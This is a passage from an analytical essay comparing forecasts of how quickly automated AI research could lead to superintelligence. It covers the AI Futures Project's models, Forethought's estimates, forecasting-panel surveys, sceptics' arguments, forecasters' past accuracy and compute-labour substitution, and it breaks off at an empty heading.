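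Next, AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once coding is automated, a company runs short of chips for experiments, and writing code even faster helps less and less. Better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment. This stage ends when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary.

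In the final stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. In some runs of the model, it then reaches superintelligence within months. In others, progress stalls until the company has more chips. The outcome depends mostly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

The group summarises that contest in one ratio, the time each doubling of the research multiplier takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. In the AI 2027 forecast the ratio was about 0.7, so the first ten doublings together took a little over three times as long as the first. In the new model's median run, the ratio is 1.2 when only taste is improving, so ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first. Because the inputs are uncertain, the ratio is below 1 in 38% of runs and 0.7 or lower in 17%.

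Forethought's equations give a similar ratio. If returns to software research are r, each doubling of the multiplier takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Forethought's median r of 1.2 gives a ratio of 0.89. The AI 2027 forecast's ratio of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about 2.1, and the new model's ratio of 1.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.8. The AI Futures Project's implied r has therefore moved from well above Forethought's median to below it. The probability of acceleration is also higher under Forethought's prior (58%) than in the new model (38%). This comparison somewhat understates the new model's speed, because the model's ratio excludes further gains from coding and additional chips.

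### What the model gives and what its authors believe

With Lifland's inputs, the new model gives a 38% chance of getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as the AI 2027 median. The group attributes most of the slower forecast to its new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which it bases on how fast AI has passed through the human range on other skills. Growth in computing power makes very long takeoffs less likely, because a takeoff that stalls can resume when more chips arrive.

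The model gives a 26% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%, which moves the median from above three years to below three. His main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These effects take longer to matter than better software does, but he thinks they could be significant within a year. He also thinks that a company with an enormous supply of AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

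Kokotajlo drew his distribution by eye. He started with the model's output from his own inputs, which favour fast progress more than Lifland's do, and moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he calls the model the best that exists on the subject, but he trusts it less on takeoff speed than on when automation will arrive. He is also unsure about its finding that takeoffs are faster when automation comes early, because companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power if automation comes late.

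In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with an 80th percentile of ten years or a bit more. He also warned against estimating the time between milestones by subtracting their median dates. His median dates for the automated coder and for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything were three years apart, but his median for the gap between them was about 1.25 years.

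Wide distributions like this are common even among people close to the project. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, gives one in *My AI Opinions* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He uses different milestones, starting with AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and ending with AI obviously smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. His median is four years.

| Forecast | From | To | Probabilities |
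|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI able to automate all of them | 50% within 3 years |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 10% within 3 months, 50% within 13 months, at least 10% after more than 70 years |
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 26% within 1 year, 43% within 3 years |
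| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 years |
| *My AI Opinions* | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI smarter than top experts in 90% of fields | 25% within 1 year, 50% within 4 years, 75% within 10 years |

These rows cover different amounts of progress. A takeoff that starts when AI can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks has much further to go than one that starts with a superhuman coder, so Davidson's three years could involve faster progress than a two-year gap between later milestones.

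### The August 2026 revision

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI's coding had improved faster than he expected. He moved it to November 2027 in the next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August. Lifland's median was January 2030, and Halstead's was January 2029. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive in late 2070 or later.

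That revision also changed the takeoff part of the model. Earlier versions let AI benefit from better software as soon as it existed. In practice, a company has to train a new model before it can use most improvements, so the group now simulates the leading model's training run. This lengthens takeoff somewhat with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs, and particularly reduces the chance of the fastest takeoffs. Forethought's basic model doesn't include this training delay.

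According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead then adjusted the results by hand. Kokotajlo and Lifland again forecast a faster takeoff, which Lifland did mainly because of automation in hardware and the wider economy. Halstead changed both ends of the distribution for the time from automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

To allow for faster chip production, Halstead gives each run a maximum length, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. If, for example, 40% of runs would otherwise last more than five years, the limits reduce that share to 20%, because half of those runs are limited to two or five years. He also worries that real research involves steps that the model omits and that AI cannot do in parallel, so he gives each run a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum. If 20% of runs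 would otherwise finish in less than six months, 15% still do.

Halstead's numbers are round because nobody has data on the minimum or maximum length of a takeoff. But because they are stated, a critic can change one and see how the result changes. Lifland's increase from 43% to 60% is harder to examine this way because he gives his reasons but not how much each one contributes. Both published probabilities combine a model's output with a judgment about what the model leaves out.

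The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its earlier forecasts were unclear about this. The written explanation implied that they allowed for government intervention and other deliberate delays, but the forecasters had hardly considered such delays, and some had assumed there would be none. This makes comparisons between the August figures and earlier ones slightly unreliable.

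### The November 2026 update

In August the group judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, it concluded that AI was already speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

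Together these forecasts imply a fast takeoff. AI that beats experts at virtually everything also beats them at AI research, so it cannot arrive before a superhuman researcher. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman researcher a 75% chance of arriving in 2027 and expert-beating AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year. Then the forecaster must think that if the researcher does arrive in 2027, expert-beating AI has a two-in-three chance of following before the year ends. If the researcher arrived in July, that would leave about six months. Superintelligence, as the group defines it, would come after expert-beating AI.

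Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research taste linearly gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI increases their output gives mid-2028. They also cite a toy model by Davidson that predicts superintelligence in around a year if software progress can accelerate without more hardware.

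They also went back to the AI Futures Model and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the median date later, because the acceleration then looks less steep.

This filtering makes sense if the model is broadly right and only its inputs were wrong. But even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, fewer than 4% of runs had shown a speed-up that large so soon, so the filtered forecast depends on a small minority of runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss in both the model's inputs and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion. If the structure is wrong, choosing the runs that best match the present may not give a good forecast. The starting point is also uncertain,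 because METR's range for the total speed-up was wide.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but thinks it goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and says he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that much of the shift was overdue, since the AI companies had been describing faster internal progress for months.

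Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, now also takes a very fast takeoff seriously. Speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He described superintelligence as AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. AI had not yet taken over AI research when he spoke, so it would have to do so soon, and superintelligence would have to follow within months. He must therefore consider each of these steps at least a third likely.

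If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and then doubled world output within a year, there would have been no time for the earlier four-year doubling that defines a slow takeoff in Christiano's 2018 test. His new forecast still gives a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year.

Kokotajlo, still at the fast end, gives more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, who expects full automation to take much longer, gives the same event around a 20% chance.

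### Converting months into years of progress

Comparing these forecasts with Forethought's requires knowing how much progress separates the milestones. Forethought roughly estimates that AI 2027's median amounts to six years of progress in eight months, an average of nine times the 2020–2024 pace.

The six-year figure is much less certain than that arithmetic might suggest, because it assumes that each tenfold improvement in rank among researchers takes about 0.75 orders of magnitude more effective compute. If it took 0.5, the distance would be four years and the average pace six times that of 2020–2024; if it took 1, the distance would be eight years and the pace twelve times as fast. Nobody can measure this relationship above the level of the best human, because there are no people left to rank.

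AI 2027's median human-only times from superhuman coder to superintelligent researcher add up to 23 years of software research, which gives a different estimate of the distance. Software supplied about half of overall progress in 2020–2024, so if those 23 years were as productive as that period, they would amount to 11.5 years of overall progress. Making that much progress in eight months would require about 17 times the 2020–2024 pace. The true figure is probably lower, because a fixed staff would face diminishing returns, but it could easily be well above nine.

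Converting a whole distribution is even harder, because forecasters are uncertain about the distance as well as the speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The gap between those milestones would then take no time because there would be nothing left to do, but dividing a fixed distance by the time taken would wrongly count this as infinitely fast progress. For the same reason, the shortest 10% of gaps in a forecast are not necessarily the 10% with the fastest progress.

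With those reservations, the method also gives a rough pace of progress for Lifland's two-year median from automated coder to superintelligence. Forethought counts about ten years of progress between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, and the automated coder comes earlier, so two years would mean at least five times the 2020–2024 pace on average. In Forethought's median run, the first two years bring about 5.8 years of progress, or 2.9 times that pace. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since Lifland expects computing power to keep growing and Forethought holds it fixed. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, it would add about one year of progress over the two years, only a quarter of the difference.

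## The low estimates: forecasting panels and sceptics of a long acceleration

Forecasting panels put lower odds on a sharp acceleration than Forethought or the AI Futures Project does. In an August 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI progress was to triple in pace before 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records. Much of the gap between these figures and Forethought's 60% comes from the wording of the question, but some of it is a real disagreement about what full automation would do.

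### The METR pilot

Eight experts and ten superforecasters took part. METR chose experts who had done technical research in machine learning or had experience forecasting AI progress, and it warns that they do not represent AI experts in general. The superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament or done well on the public platform Good Judgment Open.

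Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At that rate, an average year's progress from those six years would take four months. Growth from any source counted, including bigger purchases of chips. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate sharply, and expected any speed-up to come mainly from improvements made after a model's main training run.

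Six years of progress in two is harder to achieve than three years in one, because the faster pace has to last longer. Forethought's median run easily meets the one-year threshold. It narrowly misses the two-year threshold, with 5.8 years of progress (at the 2020–2024 pace) in its first two years, unless the company also adds chips. The deadline in the pilot's question makes the threshold even harder to meet, because the last two-year period that ends before 2029 starts in January 2027. If progress continued at its 2018–2024 pace until full automation arrived in July 2027, the remaining 18 months would have to bring 5.5 years of progress, at 3.7 times that pace. If automation arrived in January 2028, five years of progress would have to happen in one year.

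METR also asked how the answers would change after certain test results. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, while the experts' would barely move, from 20% to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the two groups about acceleration. Both groups would still think a tripling by the deadline was unlikely, giving it about a one in five chance.

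The experts may have found the result informative even though their median rose by only half a point. If three experts moved from 5%, 20% and 60% to 15%, 20% and 80% after seeing it, two would have changed their minds considerably, but the median would still be 20%. With eight experts, the median depends only on the middle two answers. METR calls some of its summary figures fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

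Neither group would have learned much from AI success on shorter tasks. Many participants already expected AI to exceed human performance by 2027 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems that take people about a day. One doubted that the benchmark captures novelty and open-ended planning, and another expected developers to train their models specifically to do well on it. The groups disagreed about what would follow if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

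The groups disagreed most about consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the experts' estimates remained far higher. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects either way.

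### How 20% and 60% can both be right

The pilot condition closest to Forethought's starting point is that experts agree AI can replace human researchers. Under that condition, the pilot's experts gave a probability above one half, which is compatible with Forethought's 60%. Their 20% estimate is lower because it also covers futures in which AI cannot yet replace researchers.

A forecaster might accept the 60% and think a fast period impossible without full automation. If she gives full automation a one-in-three chance of arriving before 2029, then, leaving timing aside, she gets a 20% chance of a fast period. To get the superforecasters' 8%, she would have to give full automation about a 13% chance.

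Once she allows for the two-year period, she can think automation more likely and still give a low answer. Suppose she puts the chance of automation before 2029 at 50%, as Kokotajlo did for a superhuman researcher in August 2026. She divides this into 20% for the start of 2027 or earlier, 20% for the following year, and 10% for dates too late to affect her answer. She gives a 60% chance of six years of progress in two if automation arrives by the start of 2027, and a 30% chance if it arrives during the following year, because the pace would then have to be much higher. Her answer to METR's question is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 18%.

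None of this accounts for the disagreement of the superforecasters who stayed sceptical after assuming that AI could replace researchers. They disagree with Forethought about the acceleration itself.

### Judgment and simulation

A panellist's estimate of 20% can reflect anything she thought of, including factors a simulation leaves out. She might have considered a government stepping in, a company running out of money, or a flaw in the whole argument that nobody has modelled. That breadth is an advantage, but other people can examine her reasoning only if she writes it down. It also leaves room for misunderstanding, and METR found signs in the written explanations that some participants had interpreted the concepts differently, even though it had tried to define them.

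Forecasts can depend on the method even when the inputs are the same. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI and other dangers. Analysts later fed some of those forecasts into two models of when transformative AI will arrive, Epoch AI's Direct Approach and Ajeya Cotra's model, which uses comparisons with biology. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the Direct Approach's output was more aggressive than the forecasters' own overall views. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports the same pattern for the superforecasters and Cotra's model.

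So differences in inputs do not explain all of the gap between panels and simulations. The forecasters may have allowed for obstacles that the models omit, or they may equally have resisted a conclusion that followed from their own beliefs. The comparison does not show which explanation is correct.

Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project's improvements to its own model moved its median date for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years. These improvements changed the group's views more than the new evidence from that period did, even though the group argues in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that building a model makes it easier to incorporate new data. Because revising a model can shift its forecast this much, a panellist has some reason to treat any one model's output as a single piece of evidence.

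### Larger panels and indirect questions

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025 it devoted a round to the idea that AI could cause an explosion in AI capabilities by improving AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the results. It covers things that would probably change if that happened, such as coding scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres, but does not include a probability of acceleration.

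The median expert expected the market value of leading AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee to $20 million by the end of 2030. A company whose AI had replaced its researchers could be worth far more per employee, so the forecast suggests that the median expert did not expect full automation by then. But it is weak evidence about takeoff speed, because share prices could fall for unrelated reasons, or a company could keep its staff and give them other work. Forecasters might also give low figures either because they expect automation to come late or because they expect it to disappoint.

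The answer to another LEAP question is easy to mistake for a probability. The panel described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of rapid progress. On average, experts predicted that 23% of panellists would judge in 2030 that the rapid scenario had best matched events. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario, then corrected its report after criticism. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will.

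The panel's experts also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, they find that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

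### The case against a long software-only acceleration

Many serious sceptics now accept that AI will speed up AI research. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is broadly sympathetic to these sceptics and argues that their best objections concern only speed and scale. They expect AI to improve AI more slowly, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and society to change more gradually than the fast forecasters predict. One of their reasons is that the fast forecasters predict the largest and quickest transformation in human history within a few years, and such predictions deserve a low prior probability. Williams grants that none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive.

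Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett question the order of events in most takeoff scenarios, in which AI takes over AI research while people still do most other work. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that AI will affect the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs. In their view, most of a researcher's work depends less on abstract reasoning than on acting independently, handling images and other media as well as text, and keeping track of a long, complicated project. An AI that could do all of that could do most other jobs too, and companies would earn far more by deploying it across the economy than by confining it to research.

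They also draw on economic history. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises their estimate that research and development has contributed only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. Using new technology also requires infrastructure, tools and workers, which a company cannot produce by running more AI researchers in a data centre.

If they are right, software may never improve rapidly on a fixed stock of chips in the way that Forethought models. AI would reach full research automation later than its performance on reasoning tests suggests, and by then it would also be changing chip production, energy supply and everything else. This is a reason to doubt a sudden jump from inside one company, but a weaker reason to doubt fast progress overall, because automating chip factories would relieve a shortage that otherwise slows research.

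The source of AI's economic value also doesn't determine how fast AI improves. An AI company could earn nearly all its revenue from customers in other industries while its own software improved at five times the old pace. To show that such an acceleration would be short, Erdil and Barnett need a further claim about research itself, for example that a shortage of chips for experiments would soon cancel the benefit of extra researchers. They also don't think AI will stay limited. In a discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of them wrote that AI will in the long run match or exceed people at virtually everything.

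The economists Jones and Tonetti make a related argument with a mathematical model. In it, producing goods and ideas takes many tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another, so the slowest tasks, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. For example, suppose a project has ten steps of equal length that must be done in order. If AI makes nine of them instantaneous and people still do the tenth, the project finishes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in AI can make it faster.

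Jones and Tonetti fit their model to the history of automation and find that automation makes growth accelerate, but "remarkably" slowly. In their model, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. These figures are for economic output, which could lag well behind AI's capabilities. They also depend on people continuing to do some of the tasks. Forethought's definition of full automation leaves no human tasks in AI research, so any weak link there would have to be something else, such as computing power or the time needed to train models.

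Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* makes a more practical objection, which has held up less well. It argues that AI improves at many tasks a little at a time, and that each further task costs more to solve as scaling gets more expensive. It predicts much more reliable tools, but no systems intelligent enough to transform whole fields. Mathematics has since become a counterexample. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and hundreds of other significant open problems by October, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Costs may still rise from task to task, but evidently that did not keep AI from transforming at least one field.

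### Replies to the November 2026 forecasts

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects mainly to one step in the AI Futures Project's forecast, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. In the group's model, this step takes only more AI research. But AI may also need data from other fields, which a superhuman AI researcher might have no quick way to collect.

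The new evidence behind the forecasts came from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which concerned only the automation of AI research. People who already believed that progress would stall before AI surpassed experts in everything else therefore have no new reason to change their minds. Some sceptics go further and hold that AI can learn to solve real problems only by working on them. If they are right, an AI that needs to learn from the results of a six-month project has to wait six months for those results, however fast it runs.

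Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but says he has not studied it enough to take a firm position. Mowshowitz also finds the forecast too aggressive, but unlike Tadepalli he accepts the step that makes its takeoff fast. He expects that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that could do all white-collar work.

Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind went from far behind Anthropic and OpenAI to roughly level with them on public models in about six months, though he accepts that its internal models may still lag. If AI's help with research already determined who was ahead, the companies with the best internal models should be pulling away. But DeepMind's researchers use AI too, so faster research could partly explain its recovery. The recovery is therefore clearer evidence against one company locking in a lead than against the whole industry speeding up.

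His remaining objections concern how much of Anthropic's measured acceleration came from AI rather than from extra computing power for experiments. They make the November forecast's starting point less certain, but they don't imply any limit on how fast progress could eventually become.

### What the forecasters' record shows

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. It found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

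Forecasters closer to the AI safety community predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast results for the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo overestimated the pace of progress, the opposite error from the superforecasters. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

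| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, late 2025: best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% | At least 33% |
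| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| 421 survey respondents: best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Same respondents: best score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Same respondents: best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
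| Same respondents: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some of these misses are less informative than others. The LiveCodeBench score of 33% comes from only 15 problems, so solving two or three more would change it a lot. The questions also overlap, because a model that reasons better will do better at both mathematics and programming. Someone who failed to foresee reasoning models could therefore get several answers wrong because of one mistake. Todd attributes his own early errors mostly to setting his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, when in fact the faster trend continued.

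*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that could be settled by mid-2025. Those questions covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

The same tournament also produced errors about two inputs to effective compute, which bear more directly on takeoff than any test score. The superforecasters expected algorithms to become more efficient by 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and the experts expected 0.15 to 0.23. Epoch AI's estimate for training efficiency, which Forethought uses, works out at 0.40 to 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, about twice the top of either range. The participants' forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was also proved wrong before that date. People who underestimate the ordinary pace of progress will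 probably also underestimate the chance of exceeding a multiple of the 2018–2024 pace.

Still, someone can forecast benchmarks accurately and be wrong about takeoff. Among the 421 respondents, those who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose predicted dates for advanced AI are far apart largely because they disagree about how much can be inferred from benchmark scores. A correct forecast of next year's scores would not settle that disagreement. RE-Bench tasks, for example, have clear feedback and little else going on at the same time, while real AI research involves enormous codebases and many projects at once.

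The forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, but Todd notes that most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. That fits the sceptics' view that impressive AI abilities can take a long time to affect the wider economy, although slow adoption by other industries need not slow research inside an AI company.

The past errors therefore affect forecasts of when full automation will arrive much more than forecasts of how much it will speed up research. Suppose a superforecaster gets her 8% by giving full automation a 20% chance of arriving in time, and a 40% chance of tripling the pace if it does. After seeing how badly she underestimated AI in mathematics and programming, she might double the 20%, raising her answer to 16%. But no forecaster has a record on the 40%, because AI has never taken over research completely. Her best evidence for that number is how much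 AI's partial help has changed the pace of research so far, which METR tried to measure at Anthropic.

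## How much faster research would go at first

In Forethought's model, if software improves twice as fast on the first day after full automation, every later doubling takes half as long and the peak pace is twice as high. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software would at first improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This range comes from a few researchers' guesses and one short calculation, because no company has ever had 900 times as much research labour on the same chips. Since the paper came out in August 2025, though, AI has taken over much of the coding at AI companies, which gives some evidence of how much extra labour helps.

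### Where the range comes from

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Ask five researchers for the total gain | 10 |
| Ask them about each source of gain separately | 28 |
| Ask researchers how much less compute would slow them down | 21 |
| AI 2027's itemised analysis | 5 for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman researcher |
| Simple growth model | 15 |

When five researchers estimated how much ASARA would speed up AI progress as a whole, their answers ran from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double this to 10 for software alone, because software supplied only half of recent progress. The same five people also estimated each benefit separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, and multiplying those estimates gives a total of 14, or 28 for software alone. The benefits may overlap, since a bug caught in a small experiment can't ruin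 a big one, and multiplying them would then count some of the gain twice. But people may also underrate a long list of small gains when they have to give a single number.

The estimate of 21 starts from a survey in which AI 2027's forecasters asked researchers how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of their computing power. The researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly. In Forethought's simple growth model, which gives labour and compute equal weight, the same cut slows progress by 68%. The surveyed researchers therefore think compute matters less than the model assumes, although ASARA would reduce the compute available per researcher by much more than a factor of ten.

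AI 2027's own figures of 5 and 417 are for two different systems, one less capable than ASARA and one more capable.

In the growth model, progress would at first be 15 times as fast, the product of a 5.5-fold speedup from faster thinking and a 2.8-fold speedup from more researchers. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies labour by 30, and labour has a weight of 0.5, so the first speedup is 30^0.5. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less because some of their work is duplicated. Duplication lowers the exponent to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second speedup is 30^0.3. This assumes that faster thinking causes no duplication. If it caused as much as extra researchers do, the total speedup would be 900^0.3, or 7.7.

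The estimates from the four methods that give a number for ASARA itself have a geometric mean of about 17, more than twice Davidson and Houlden's median of 8. They chose a lower number because they expect AI systems less capable than ASARA to have already sped up research and found many of the easier improvements, leaving less for ASARA to add. They don't calculate the size of this effect. They picked 8 as a deliberately cautious round number, with a range from 2 to 32.

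### When researchers run out of chips

How much a fixed stock of chips would hold back AI researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% cheaper relative to computing power and a company responds by using 2% more researchers per chip, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity of zero means research needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

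A standard formula from economics shows what follows. With labour and compute measured as multiples of their starting amounts, and equal weight on each, it is:

pace of software progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity. Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and the pace can never exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 1 the formula turns into Forethought's Cobb–Douglas function, which has no cap.

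The table applies this to a fourfold increase in labour, to ASARA and to unlimited labour. ASARA counts as a 231-fold increase, which is 30 for speed times 30^0.6 for numbers.

| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 4 times the labour | Pace with ASARA | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 10 | 512 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 15 | no limit |
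| 2.6 | 2.3 | 79 | no limit |

Forethought's median speed-up of 8 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.85, and the ends of its range correspond to about 0.5 and 1.3. The range therefore already partly reflects the concern that chips could limit research. But the rest of the simulation uses an elasticity of 1, so chips never cap the gains from further labour.

The formula also undermines a thought experiment that Davidson and Houlden cite. If an AI company's progress would collapse with a thirtieth of its researchers, each thinking a thirtieth as fast, then perhaps the reverse change would speed progress up enormously. But with an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour by a factor of 231 makes progress 116 times slower, while raising it by the same factor only doubles the pace. A collapse in the first case therefore doesn't imply a large speed-up in the second.

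Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade, and how far the companies shifted towards it indicates how well it replaces labour. When they counted all the compute used for research, the elasticity was about 2.6, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

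They then measured compute by how many full-scale experiments it could run. The largest models grew so quickly that a full-scale experiment became more expensive, even as computation became cheaper. This measure gave an estimated elasticity of about −0.1, which amounts to zero because a true elasticity can't be negative. By the formula above, ASARA would speed up software progress 79-fold on the first estimate and not at all on the second. Data from four companies can't settle which estimate is right, because the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

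Davidson had replied to the general objection a few months earlier, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He doubts that elasticities measured in ordinary industries apply to a huge increase in research labour, because AI researchers could reorganise their work around whatever is scarce. They could choose experiments more carefully and run more of them at small scale. Better algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments at any given level of capability.

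He also appeals to history. Companies have bought far more compute, but their largest models have grown too, so the number of full-scale experiments they can run has not risen much. If those experiments were a hard limit on progress, adding researchers should have stopped helping. This is a fair argument against an elasticity near zero but a weaker one against 0.7, which would have allowed progress to continue and would still cap the gain from ASARA at a factor of five.

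It is also unclear how much past progress came from researchers' ideas. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most software progress, and that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few techniques that work better at larger scale. Gains from those techniques would mostly stop if the stock of chips were fixed. Some existing estimates of software progress could also change nearly tenfold under different statistical assumptions, which makes it hard to express future progress as a multiple of the past pace.

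### How much AI helps researchers now

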